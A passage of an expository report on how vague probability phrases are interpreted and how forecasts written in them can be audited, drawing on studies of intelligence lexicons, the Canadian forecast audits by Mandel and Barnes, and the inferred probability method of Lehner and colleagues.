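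Some evidence suggests that people also agree less about what negative phrases mean than positive ones. Ho and colleagues had intelligence analysts rate how well each probability fitted a phrase. Among the British analysts, the best-fitting values had a standard deviation of 28 points for "unlikely" and 20 for "likely", and the gap was wider between "highly unlikely" (27) and "very likely" (11). Misreading may explain part of this difference. Kucharski discards extreme quiz answers before analysis partly because some people may read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". Even with those answers included, the quiz answers for "unlikely" varied only slightly more than those for "likely", so the difference may be small outside groups like these analysts.

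However, a spread of 25 percentage points can matter more for low probabilities. Readings of "likely" from 60% to 85% differ by a factor of 1.4, but readings of "unlikely" from 5% to 30% differ by a factor of six, which could decide whether someone buys insurance.

### How context shifts the reading

Seeing a probability phrase in context can make readers disagree more about what it means. In 1982, Ruth Beyth-Marom had political forecasters translate 14 common phrases into numbers, first in isolation and then in paragraphs from their own organisation's reports. For most phrases, their answers varied more in context, and Budescu and Wallsten note that two later studies found the same. Beyth-Marom suggested three explanations. The paragraphs contained other vague terms, such as "hostile activities", that readers interpreted differently. Readers may have given their own estimate of the event's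 likelihood instead of interpreting the phrase. They may also have let the importance of the outcome affect the number.

Readers' views of an event affect how they interpret a probability word. The US National Weather Service allowed its forecasters to use "chance" only for a 30%, 40% or 50% probability of rain. Budescu and Wallsten describe an experiment in which these forecasters read "chance" as 39% when it referred to a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and as 18% when it referred to life-threatening effects from a flu shot. They evidently adjusted the word to the base rate, despite its prescribed meaning in their work. Budescu and Wallsten conclude that "meanings cannot be legislated".

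Readers can take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is more severe. Mellers and colleagues report that "a good chance" of being assaulted sounded more probable to most people than "a good chance" of rain tomorrow.

These effects complicate any audit that relies on inferred probabilities. Suppose an advisor writes "there is a chance" about both common and rare events. Readers who know which events are rare will give those lower numbers, and the converted forecasts will show discrimination that came from the readers rather than the advisor. Telling readers to set aside their own beliefs may reduce this problem, but the weather forecasters' answers suggest it won't eliminate the problem. Assigning each phrase a fixed number avoids crediting the advisor with the readers' knowledge, but ignores how people read the sentence.

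### The official lexicons

Organisations that publish many forecasts have tried to set fixed meanings for probability words anyway. The table compares the lexicon in US Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American analysts, with the British "yardstick", NATO's standard and the four phrases that the UN climate panel uses most. The yardstick also assigns ranges, but the table gives their midpoints, as listed in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025).

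| Phrase | US Directive 203 | UK yardstick (midpoint) | NATO | UN climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 1–5% | 2.5% | – | – |
| Very or highly unlikely | 5–20% | 15% | under 10% | under 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 30% | 10–40% | under 33% |
| Realistic possibility | – | 45% | – | – |
| Even chance | 45–55% | – | 40–60% | – |
| Likely | 55–80% | 65% | 60–90% | over 66% |
| Very or highly likely | 80–95% | 85% | over 90% | over 90% |
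| Almost certain | 95–99% | 97.5% | – | – |

An event with an 85% chance is "very likely" to an American analyst but only "likely" to a NATO one. The climate panel's ranges overlap, since "likely" covers anything over 66% and "very likely" anything over 90%. To use the threshold score from the previous section, an auditor would first have to cap "likely" at 90%.

According to Ho and colleagues, small committees wrote most of these lexicons without studying readers. Even professionals don't always read the phrases as intended. Ho and colleagues found that British analysts' readings of most phrases fitted the American lexicon better than an older British one. Dhami and colleagues asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets to interpret the phrases in English. Their median for "likely" was 70%, close to the official values, but they put "realistic possibility" at 60% instead of 45%,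 and "remote chance" at 30% instead of 2.5%. The median for "remote chance" was 5% in Kucharski's sample of mostly native English speakers, so the Dutch participants may have been unfamiliar with the idiom.

Intelligence reports often also give a confidence level of low, medium or high, which describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgment rather than the probability of the event. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a 90% forecast that rests on one unreliable informant. A reader can easily take "we have high confidence that the bank will cut rates" to mean that a cut is very likely. Under Directive 203, analysts should therefore not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The climate panel also has a separate confidence scale, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Auditors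 should record confidence and likelihood separately, and not convert "high confidence" into 90% unless the text makes clear that it refers to the probability of the event.

### Whether lexicons work

*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes an experiment that David Budescu and colleagues published in 2009. Participants read sentences from the climate panel's reports and estimated what probability the authors meant. One group had no guidance, another could consult the panel's lexicon, and a third saw the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely" followed by "90% chance or greater". The third group's estimates agreed best with the official meanings and were less drawn towards 50%. Printing the numbers beside the words also worked better in a later study in 24 countries and 17 languages.

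Letting readers consult the lexicon helps much less. Ho and colleagues found that when participants could consult the panel's table while reading, only 27% of British and 25% of Australian best estimates fell within the official ranges. They then built a lexicon from American readers' interpretations, setting the boundary between two phrases at the point where one began to fit better than the other. This raised agreement to 50% in Britain and 45% in Australia. A similar lexicon, built from the interpretations of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts, matched 79% of the readings of 27 British analysts, compared with 53% for the American lexicon and 56% for the older British one.

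Defining probability phrases by how readers use them therefore seems to help, though part of the gain may come from wider ranges, which include more readers' answers. For example, the climate panel uses "very likely" only for probabilities above 90%, while the range based on readers' usage starts at 75%. If every phrase covered 0% to 100%, the lexicon would match every reader's answer, but its phrases would no longer distinguish one probability from another.

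Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the American lexicon of probability phrases in 2019. When the official range followed each phrase in brackets, readers' own ranges matched the official ones by 66% on average, compared with 32% when readers had no guidance. Neither a link to the full table nor a pop-up note under the cursor substantially improved the match.

The measure behind these figures divides the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total span of the two. Readers therefore lose marks for being more precise than the lexicon. Someone who takes "even chance" to mean 45% to 55% scores only 50% against NATO's range of 40% to 60%, despite falling entirely within it. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed Wintle's data in 2021 using the share of the reader's range that falls within the official one, by which this reader scores 100%. Agreement rose in every format and remained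 higher with printed numbers.

In their own experiment, Mandel and Irwin tested whether a probability word adds anything when the number is already given. Participants from Canada and the United States saw NATO's lexicon and then a fictional analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or die). The forecast gave the word "likely" or "unlikely", the corresponding numerical range, or both. Among the 902 people who had seen the full lexicon, 40% of those given only the word put their best estimate within the official range, compared with 69% of those given only the range and 69% of those given both.

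For those who saw only the word, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, although participants had read the lexicon moments earlier. Almost a quarter of this group answered exactly 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw both word and number and 3% of those who saw only the number. About one in ten gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimates, which Mandel and Irwin interpret as an inability to translate the word into a number. The word "half" in the scenario may have prompted some of these answers, but it appeared in every version, so it cannot easily explain the difference between groups. Even after Mandel and Irwin excluded everyone who answered about 50%, agreement was still worse among those who saw only the word.

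In Kucharski's quiz, at least 80% of respondents placed "likely" within NATO's range without seeing any lexicon. The samples and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast suggests that surveys of isolated words can overstate how well people will understand those words in a forecast. Printing the numerical range does not fully solve the problem, since 31% of the readers who were shown it still gave a best estimate outside it.

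### What rounding to seven words costs

Even if every reader followed the lexicon exactly, a forecaster limited to its seven phrases could not distinguish 56% from 79%. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy in 2018 with data from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence agencies' research arm. As Mellers and colleagues explain, Friedman's team replaced each of more than 750,000 numerical forecasts by over 1,700 people with the midpoint of its range, then recalculated the Brier scores. Superforecasters are the top 2% of participants each year.

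| Forecasters | Mean Brier score before rounding | Increase with seven unequal ranges, as in US practice | Increase with seven equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 10.4% |

Rounding hurts the best forecasters most because their finer distinctions carry information. Equal ranges hurt them more than the American ranges, which are narrower at both ends. This is probably because the lowest equal range has a midpoint of about 7%, so a forecast of 1% becomes about 7%. Extreme forecasts don't explain the whole loss, since Friedman and colleagues found that the result did not depend on them, the type of question or the choice of proper score.

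The loss is still modest. A 6.1% increase on a score of 0.093 is about 0.006, or roughly 0.003 on the scale used here, because the tournaments counted the errors for both outcomes, as Brier did. Variation in how people read "likely" adds about 0.01. For most forecasters, then, a shared seven-word scale would lose little accuracy if readers interpreted it correctly, and misreading causes the larger losses.

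### The dispute over words and numbers

The first argument for expressing probabilities in words is that numbers can give false precision. The US National Intelligence Council argued in 2007 that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Budescu and Wallsten argue more generally that a statement of probability can be no more precise than the uncertainty it describes, which can be no more precise than the event. For example, "There is a 70% chance that noon will be warm" gives an exact probability for an undefined event. A forecaster whose evidence supports only a rough range, say 60% to 80%, can honestly write "likely", but "70%" would express a belief the forecaster does not hold.

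Budescu and Wallsten argue that a phrase can also convey more than a numerical range, because both give a rough location and a degree of imprecision, but a phrase can also indicate which values within the range are more plausible. In one of their experiments, people bid on lotteries after independent forecasters had described the chances in words. About half the time, the bidders thought the forecaster's phrase suited the intended probability better than any other phrase that forecaster used, which is impressive given how freely the forecasters chose their words. Words are also easier to produce, and some readers struggle with percentages. Numbers can be ambiguous too, since readers can take "70%" to mean exactly, about or at least 70%.

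The objection about false precision is strong against single numbers but weak against numerical ranges. A forecaster can write "60% to 80%" when the evidence is poor and "68% to 72%" when it is good, whereas the official range for "likely" stays the same however much the analyst knows. The rounding results also show that the extra precision is close to worthless for untrained forecasters but valuable for the best ones, so readers can use an advisor's record to judge whether that advisor's decimals mean anything.

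The ease of expressing probabilities in words mainly benefits the writer. Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but receive them as numbers. Beyth-Marom suspected that some forecasters like words because they make accuracy harder to check. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, less numerate readers also agreed less well with the lexicon, though it is reasonable to worry about giving them numbers.

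Words can also convey unwanted meaning beyond the probability. "There is some chance that the treatment will work" and "it is doubtful that the treatment will work" may describe the same probability, but only the first encourages the patient to try it. Mellers and colleagues report that the American joint chiefs of staff gave the 1961 invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success and wrote that it had "a fair chance". The report's author later said they expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but President Kennedy allegedly thought it meant that success was more likely. Nobody can know whether a number would have changed the decision.

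Critics of using probability words alone disagree about whether to keep them alongside numbers. Ho and colleagues recommend printing both the phrase and the number, which suits readers with different preferences. Mandel and Irwin would drop the phrase because it did not improve agreement. They also cite a study of a cancer treatment in which people overestimated the risks far more when words accompanied the numbers, and they warn that readers may mistake the range that defines "likely" for the analyst's range of uncertainty about the event. Either format is much better for an auditor than words alone because it supplies a number to score, but neither helps if the event itself is vague.

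Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) proposed a compromise in which analysts still forecast in words, but each chooses a small personal vocabulary and assigns values to its phrases in advance. An auditor could then recover the author's intended probabilities without imposing a lexicon. The scale would have to be personal because people prefer different phrases. When Wallsten and colleagues asked 21 people to pick eight phrases each from a list of 64, the group picked 60 different phrases, and only eight of these were chosen by more than five people.

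## Canadian audits: forecasts converted by a fixed code

The Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes assessments of foreign developments for the Canadian government. Its director, Alan Barnes, gave all the analysts the same set of probability phrases, with a number for each. "Very unlikely" stood for 10%, and "almost certain" for 90%. The analysts recorded the numbers in internal versions of their reports, but policymakers saw only the words. Mandel writes in Policy Options that recording the numbers reminded analysts what their words were supposed to mean. Barnes was already checking the forecasts against events when he met Mandel, who offered to do the statistics.

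Few intelligence organisations have such records. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, cites a review of 379 declassified American estimates from 1964 to 1994, only 4% of which used numbers to express uncertainty. Barnes's own analysts were also reluctant to use numbers. According to Dhami, they found it hard to calculate a number, feared that it would suggest false precision, and worried that managers would use the numbers to evaluate them.

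The code allowed nine values: 0%, 10%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 75%, 90% and 100%. Barnes based the phrases on a review of research into how people use them. The analysts knew the code when they wrote, so an auditor who applies it gets close to the probability they intended. The match is rough near the ends of the scale. For example, an analyst who thought an event was 96% likely had to choose between 90% and 100%.

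### From 3,881 judgments to 1,514 forecasts

Mandel and Barnes found 3,881 judgments in the division's reports from March 2005 to December 2011, which were written by 15 analysts. About a quarter explained past or current events, and 15% were conditional forecasts, such as "if X happens, then Y is likely to occur". The remaining 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The analysts first decided which judgments belonged in this group, and their manager made the final decision. If a report repeated a forecast, only the first appearance counted.

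Of the 2,315 unconditional forecasts, 372 had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the division considered too imprecise to convert. Another 381 had numbers but unclear outcomes. Mandel and Barnes also dropped 30 forecasts written by teams and 18 with missing data. Their main results therefore cover 1,514 forecasts, or 65% of the total.

Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. They divided the forecasts between them, except for 50 that both judged, and agreed on 90% of those. The 10% disagreement rate is fairly high for this study because it exceeds the share of forecasts that pointed the wrong way. Some of the disagreements may have been about whether an outcome was clear enough to count, which would matter less.

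The experts knew the region, which helps when an outcome is obscure, but they may also have shared the analysts' assumptions. Mandel and Barnes do not mention hiding the probabilities from the experts. An expert who has just read that something is "almost certain" may be more inclined to conclude that it happened. This would make the forecasts look more accurate. It would also make the analysts look underconfident, because more than 90% of their 90% forecasts would be judged correct.

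### How accurate the forecasts were

In about 94% of the forecasts, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened, or 50% or less to one that did not. Mandel's account in Policy Options leaves out the few forecasts of exactly 50%. The Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for forecasting the base rate every time.

Mandel and Barnes also measured discrimination with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The analysts scored 0.940. Senior analysts scored higher than junior ones (0.951 against 0.909), and forecasts that experts rated as easier scored higher than harder ones (0.966 against 0.913). Discrimination did not differ detectably between more and less important topics,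 or between forecasts for the next six months and longer ones.

Nearly all of this skill came from getting the direction right. A forecaster who ignored the analysts' exact numbers and said 94% whenever the analysts favoured an event and 6% whenever they did not would have had a Brier score of about 0.94 × 0.06, or 0.056. Nobody could have used this rule at the time, because the 94% was known only afterwards. Replacing each of the analysts' nine levels with the frequency observed at that level would have given a score of 0.240 − 0.182, or 0.058. The two scores are equal within the rounding of the published results, so the finer distinctions between phrases added almost nothing. One reason is that the analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, where a different number would have mattered most.

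The analysts did far better than the political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Forecasts by the best of those experts explained about 20% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian forecasts, and Tetlock's experts were overconfident. But Tetlock's experts answered questions that researchers had set, while the analysts wrote their own forecasts. Mandel warns in Policy Options that the many differences between the studies make quick explanations unreliable. He is sceptical both of people who declare victory for the intelligence community and of those who explain the results away.

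### Underconfidence

The calibration error was 0.016. Its square root gives a typical gap of 12.7 percentage points between a forecast level and the observed frequency. The analysts' average forecast was within a percentage point of the base rate, so they did not generally expect too many or too few events. But their probabilities were too close to 50%, by 7.6 points on average.

Mandel and Barnes give a 99% confidence interval of 7.0 to 8.2 points for this underconfidence. They treat the forecasts as independent, although 15 analysts writing about one region must often have made several forecasts about the same crisis. With clusters of ten forecasts and a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster, as in the earlier example of central banks, the interval would widen to roughly 6.5 to 8.7 points. Even with substantial clustering, chance is unlikely to explain the underconfidence.

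In a separate technical report, *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel, Barnes and Richards (2014) scored 1,422 forecasts from a somewhat different set of documents, made up of intelligence memoranda and reports by interdepartmental committees. Underconfidence was again the main bias, though the two sets probably overlap.

The analysts were more underconfident on harder topics, with a median gap of 10.6 points against 4.4 on easier ones. The gap was also larger on topics that mattered more to policymakers, at 7.1 points against 4.4. In most studies, by contrast, people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical officials, especially when the stakes were high. Few forecasts were near 50%, whereas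 many would be expected there if the analysts had only wanted to play safe. The proposed explanation is that they took a clear position and then understated their confidence in it.

This is plausible, but the study did not test it directly. Difficulty and importance together accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence. The gap in the code between 90% and 100% may have contributed, since an analyst who disliked claiming certainty had to write 90% for anything from 90% to 99%. But the gap should matter most on easy topics, so it does not explain why underconfidence was worse on hard ones. That could have happened if the experts leaned towards confirming forecasts and had more room for judgment about outcomes on hard topics.

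The difficulty ratings also call for some caution because Barnes, who ran the division, reviewed them. Raters who knew the outcomes may have been tempted to call a topic hard because the forecast had failed. But moving failed forecasts into the "hard" group would make that group look overconfident, so such hindsight would have hidden part of the pattern rather than created it.

### Making the forecasts more extreme

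An organisation that knows its forecasts are too cautious can adjust them before publication. Mandel and Barnes used the formula

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

where f is the original forecast, t is the adjusted one, and a controls the strength of the adjustment. The formula raises the odds to the power a. A forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. With a = 2.2, these become about 11 to 1, or 92%. A forecast of 50% stays where it is, and any a above 1 pushes other forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

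They tried values of a from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and 2.2 gave the lowest calibration error. The division's code did not include numbers like 92%, so they also moved each adjusted forecast to the nearest point on the original scale.

| Original forecast | Adjusted with a = 2.2 | Nearest point on the division's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0% |
| 25% | 8% | 10% |
| 40% | 29% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
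| 60% | 71% | 75% |
| 75% | 92% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 100% |

The formula cut the calibration error from 0.016 to 0.0018, and the typical gap from 12.7 points to 4.2. The version that used only the original scale did almost as well, with a gap of 4.6 points. Because the formula keeps the nine levels separate, it leaves discrimination unchanged, so the Brier score would have fallen from 0.074 to about 0.060.

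These averages don't show one drawback of the version on the original scale, which turns every 10% forecast into 0%, including the one that two countries were "very unlikely" to launch an offensive war within six months. If the true chance was 1%, forecasting 0% instead of 1% adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, but a government deciding whether to prepare for a war may care a great deal about the difference between 0% and 1%. The division could have avoided the problem by adding levels such as 1% and 99%.

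Mandel and Barnes fitted the parameter *a* to the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement. Overfitting is a small risk with only one parameter. The greater risk is that the bias changes, for example when new analysts arrive or when the current ones learn that someone is making their forecasts more extreme. A better test would fit the formula to the earlier years and score it on the later ones. Mandel and Barnes have published their data, but the catalogue's list of variables includes neither the forecasts' dates nor their wording. Other researchers can recompute the scores but would need more information to run that test or check the outcomes.

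The two researchers advise other intelligence organisations against making their forecasts more extreme without first studying their own records. They also point out that policymakers may already have learned to treat a cautious source's forecasts as more extreme than stated. If the source then corrects its forecasts without telling them, policymakers will adjust for an error that the source has already fixed.

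### Scoring "could" and "might"

Leaving out forecasts that contain no number can make a forecaster look too accurate, because the forecaster may have used "could" for the hardest questions. Mandel and Barnes therefore ran a second analysis that counted forecasts with such words as 50%, reasoning that readers are likely to take them as an even chance. The Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.097. Adding all 372 of these forecasts would have given about 0.109, so they presumably still left out some whose outcomes were unclear.

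Treating "could" as 50% gives each such forecast a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, which is a fixed penalty for failing to give a usable probability. With any other number, the average score depends on how often the events happen. The median reading of "could happen" in Kucharski's survey was 40%. At that value, a set of "could" forecasts would average 0.20 if a fifth of the events happened and 0.28 if three fifths did.

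The fixed penalty discourages evasion. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability p, and reports that probability, expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25, so writing "could" instead can never improve the expected score. If the auditor drops "could" forecasts, a forecaster can improve its average by writing "could" whenever a question is difficult. The penalty may be unfair to a writer who uses "could" as Kent recommended, to flag an important danger whose odds nobody can estimate. An auditor can allow for this by reporting the share of "could" forecasts and the score with and without them.

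The experts had marked some unclear outcomes as having partly happened, others as having partly not happened, and the rest as unknown. Mandel and Barnes coded these as 0.75, 0.25 and 0.50 respectively. This raised the Brier score of the whole set to 0.090, which implies an average of about 0.15 for the unclear cases, twice that of the clear ones.

These codes are lenient towards confident forecasts. A 90% forecast of an event that the experts marked "unknown" gets a Brier score of 0.16, but would have got 0.81 if the event had clearly failed to happen. On the harsher assumption that all 381 unclear forecasts were 90% or 10%, and that half of them were on the wrong side of 50%, they would average 0.41, and the Brier score for the whole set would rise to about 0.14.

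Mandel and Barnes tested the two exclusions separately. Combining their intermediate values for unclear outcomes with a 50% forecast for each of the 372 vague statements gives a score of about 0.12. That is over 1.5 times as bad as the headline figure of 0.074, but only about half the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. The analysts still show skill when the excluded forecasts are counted, but the headline figure describes only the forecasts that were precise enough to score.

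### Whether the topics were easy

A forecaster can get a very good Brier score by predicting that countries at peace will stay at peace. The analysts could not choose their subjects freely, because managers usually assign or help to shape the topics of intelligence reports, as Mandel notes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is …* (2019). But an analyst assigned a report on two hostile groups can still choose between forecasting the date of their next clash and forecasting only that they will not become close allies. One of the division's published examples is of the second kind, giving a 90% chance that "intense distrust" will prevent a country and a group from forming a stronger alliance.

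Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined this objection with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. They could code 2,013 of them, translating phrases such as "likely" into numbers. As in the earlier study, the forecasts showed very good calibration and discrimination but some underconfidence.

They first looked at key judgments, the conclusions that a report highlights for its readers, and found that these scored just as well as the other forecasts. The key judgments should have scored worse if analysts had improved their record by filling the body of each report with obvious predictions. This is useful evidence against padding, but it does not rule out that the key judgments were fairly easy too.

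The other test compared near-certain forecasts (5% or less, or 95% or more) with the rest. The near-certain forecasts separated events from non-events less well, and the two groups did not differ in calibration. If the good results had come mainly from easy questions, the near-certain forecasts should have separated them especially well. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* therefore rejects the idea that easy topics explain most of the skill.

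However, this test treats the analysts' certainty as a sign that a question was easy, and their certainty may have been a poor guide to that. This would fit the earlier calculation, in which the strength of a forecast added little information beyond its direction. A more direct test would compare the analysts with other people answering the same questions, or with a rule that always predicts no change.

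The remaining 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, were worded too imprecisely to code. With all of them assigned a probability of 50%, the full set was still much more accurate than several guesswork strategies. But an organisation that cannot score almost half of its forecasts knows much less about its accuracy than the good results suggest. Mandel and Barnes conclude that analysts should avoid such imprecise language, which probably also makes the forecasts less useful to readers.

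Mandel and Irwin (2021) review about a decade of this research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* and report that the forecasts were accurate but underconfident whether or not analysts had assigned numbers to them. An auditor can therefore learn something from forecasts without numbers, provided the phrases are precise enough to convert. The review adds new analyses but reuses data from the earlier studies, so it is not an independent replication. The forecasts also all come from one government's strategic intelligence analysts, whose managers checked their work, and other forecasters may have quite different biases.

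### What the readers understood

The scores so far use the numbers that the analysts intended, which policymakers never saw. *Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts From the Intelligence Consumer's Perspective* (Mandel, 2015) rescored the forecasts from the 2014 study using readers' interpretations of the phrases. People in an experiment gave a number for each phrase as it would have appeared in a report, and the median answer replaced the number from the code. The forecasts were just as accurate as before, because the code corresponded well to the average reading. People also distinguished better between the phrases when the phrases described a success than when they described a failure.

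Using readers' numbers instead of the code may correct some of the analysts' caution. The code set "almost certain" at 90%, but the median reading in Kucharski's survey was 95%. The fitted formula suggests that about 99% of the events at this level happened, so a typical reader would have been closer to that rate than the code was.

Mandel and Irwin seem to reach the opposite conclusion, finding "a substantial cost to accuracy" when readers rely on their own interpretations of the phrases. The two findings are compatible if individual readers' interpretations differ from the median. Suppose half the readers take a phrase to mean 60% and the other half take it to mean 90%, while the analyst meant 75%. The average reading is exactly right, but every reader is wrong by 15 points. These errors add 0.15², or 0.0225, to their average Brier score.

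The surveys in the previous section suggest roughly how large the loss could be. If readers disagreed as much as Kucharski's respondents did about "almost certain", their disagreement would add about 0.004 to the analysts' score of 0.074, an increase of 5%. The wider spread for "likely" would add 14%. British intelligence analysts disagreed far more about "unlikely", and their spread of 28 points would add 0.078, more than doubling the score. These estimates use spreads from other groups of readers and assume that the mean reading is as accurate as the code, so they indicate a plausible range rather than the loss that Mandel and Irwin measured.

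The loss for an individual policymaker could be larger or smaller than any of these averages, depending on how that person read the words. Mandel and Irwin recommend that intelligence organisations put numerical probabilities in their forecasts. Barnes's division could have done this by leaving in the numbers it had already written down.

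## American audits: forecasts converted by independent readers

Barnes could score the Canadian forecasts because the analysts had written down their numbers, but an outside auditor usually has only the published words. Abbot Smith, who had been Kent's deputy, describes in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* trying to find the American agencies' "batting average" by counting the right and wrong judgments in old estimates. He expected this to work, but it "proved to be impossible".

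Four decades later, many analysts still objected when Lehner, Michelson and Adelman proposed the idea. Their paper, *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (2010), lists the objections. Some said that a forecast without a definite claim cannot be right or wrong, and that nobody may ever learn whether the event happened. A warning may also lead a government to prevent the event, which makes a good forecast look bad. Others thought accuracy was the wrong standard, because a report should give policymakers understanding and options.

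The researchers answered that the difficulty of judging single cases is a reason to score many of them systematically, because experts remember their own forecasts poorly. In Tetlock's research, political analysts misremembered their forecasts as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what later happened. If warnings often prevented the events they forecast, those events should happen much less often than the forecasts implied. The researchers saw no sign of this, though eight of their first ten documents came from private publishers, whose warnings governments had less reason to act on.

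### How the method works

The inferred probability method has four steps. An auditor first extracts every future event a document mentions without conditions, keeping the document's wording even when it is vague. If the document gives no deadline, the auditor adds one.

Several readers then receive the document and the list of events. For each event, they write down the probability they infer from the document. They can leave an event blank, for instance if they see two ways to interpret it. The auditor averages their answers.

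Next, outcome raters research what happened, without having seen the document or the readers' numbers. Each works alone and answers on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "I don't know" in the middle. Lehner and colleagues counted a leaning towards true or false as a full answer. They accepted an outcome if at least one rater gave an answer and nobody contradicted it. The last step is to score the averaged probabilities against the outcomes, as with any numerical forecast.

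One of the auditors' examples comes from a 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, which described the involvement of outside actors as "not likely to be a major driver of violence or the prospects for stability". They split this forecast into two events, one about violence and one about stability, and gave both a period from January 2007 to July 2009.

Two readers inferred probabilities of 80% and 85% that outside actors would *not* be a major driver of violence, an average of 82.5%, and a third left the item blank. One outcome rater judged the statement false and the other did not know, so the forecast counted as wrong. Its absolute error, the distance between the probability and the outcome, was about 0.83, and its Brier score would be 0.68. The stability event got the same two readings, but the only rater who answered judged it true, so its absolute error was 0.17.

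The example also shows weaknesses in the method. Each outcome depended on one person's idea of a "major driver", and the 2010 report by Lehner and colleagues quotes raters' frustration with such wording: "What the heck does 'major driver' really mean?" The two events came from a single judgment about Iraq's neighbours, so they are not independent evidence. The raters were also only partly blind. They saw each event in the past tense but with its original "not", so a rater who knew that authors mostly write about what they expect could guess which way the document leaned.

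Another sentence in the same estimate said Turkey was determined to eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq. Readers put the chance that Turkey would do so at 70%, 30% and 50%, and the two raters disagreed about whether it had, so the event was not scored. Saying that a government is determined to do something does not clearly forecast that it will succeed, and the readers evidently differed on how far to treat the sentence as a forecast.

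### Fourteen documents

Lehner and colleagues applied the method to nine forecasts by Stratfor, three documents from the defence publisher Jane's, and the declassified key judgments of two National Intelligence Estimates. The readers were six employees of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, and most had a background in intelligence or policy. Three of the six read all fourteen documents.

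The documents contained 237 events. On the 201 events for which all three of these readers gave a number, their intraclass correlation was 0.70. Roughly 70% of the variation in single readers' numbers came from differences between events and 30% from differences between readers. Averaging three readers' numbers would cancel part of the disagreement and raise the correlation to about 0.88. But some readers gave consistently higher numbers than others. Their averages ranged from 62% to 71%, so if an auditor relied on only one reader, the choice of reader could shift the measured calibration by as much as nine percentage points.

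The raters settled 187 events, of which 115 happened and 72 did not. Another 50 events, about a fifth of the total, had no usable outcome. A preprint by Lehner and colleagues gives the counts behind their calibration curve.

| Average reading, rounded | Events | Number that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 1 | 8% |
| 20% | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 30% | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 40% | 15 | 7 | 47% |
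| 50% | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| 60% | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| 70% | 29 | 17 | 59% |
| 80% | 34 | 29 | 85% |
| 90% | 51 | 41 | 80% |
| 100% | 6 | 5 | 83% |

The gap between the reading and the observed frequency averaged 0.11, weighted by the number of events. The squared calibration error was 0.018, close to the 0.016 of the Canadian audit. With so few events at each level, a perfectly calibrated set of documents would still show an error of about 0.009 by chance.

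The forecasts were somewhat overconfident. For the 135 events with readings of 60% or more, the readings implied that about 108 would happen, and 99 did. The Canadian analysts were underconfident, but differences between the two audits could explain the contrast. Mistakes by outcome raters pull the observed frequencies towards 50%, which makes forecasts look overconfident. When two American raters both gave an answer, they agreed only 79% of the time. After Lehner and colleagues corrected for such mistakes, using a formula explained in a later section, the frequency at the 90% level rose from 80% to 84%. In the Canadian audit, rating errors may instead have made the analysts look underconfident.

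### Large errors with good calibration

The mean absolute error was 0.356, which seems poor given that forecasting 50% for every event would give 0.5. The readings also separated the outcomes weakly, averaging 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that did not. By these measures the documents were inaccurate, although their calibration was good.

Most of the 0.356 average error comes from the probabilities the documents expressed and would remain even with perfect calibration. When 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, four in five have an absolute error of 0.2 and the rest have 0.8, for an average of 0.32. Applying this calculation to every level in the table also gives an overall expected error of about 0.32, so miscalibration accounts for only about 0.04 of the observed error.

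Lehner and colleagues attribute the pattern to selective reporting. Writers of short documents on difficult subjects leave out the obvious, including most events with probabilities near 0% or 100%. They also describe the future mainly through events they expect to happen. As a result, 114 of the 187 readings fell between 70% and 90%. The researchers compare this to a forecaster who assigns probabilities to 100 events but reveals only ten of them, all near 75%. However good the forecaster is, the revealed forecasts will have a large average error and almost no discrimination.

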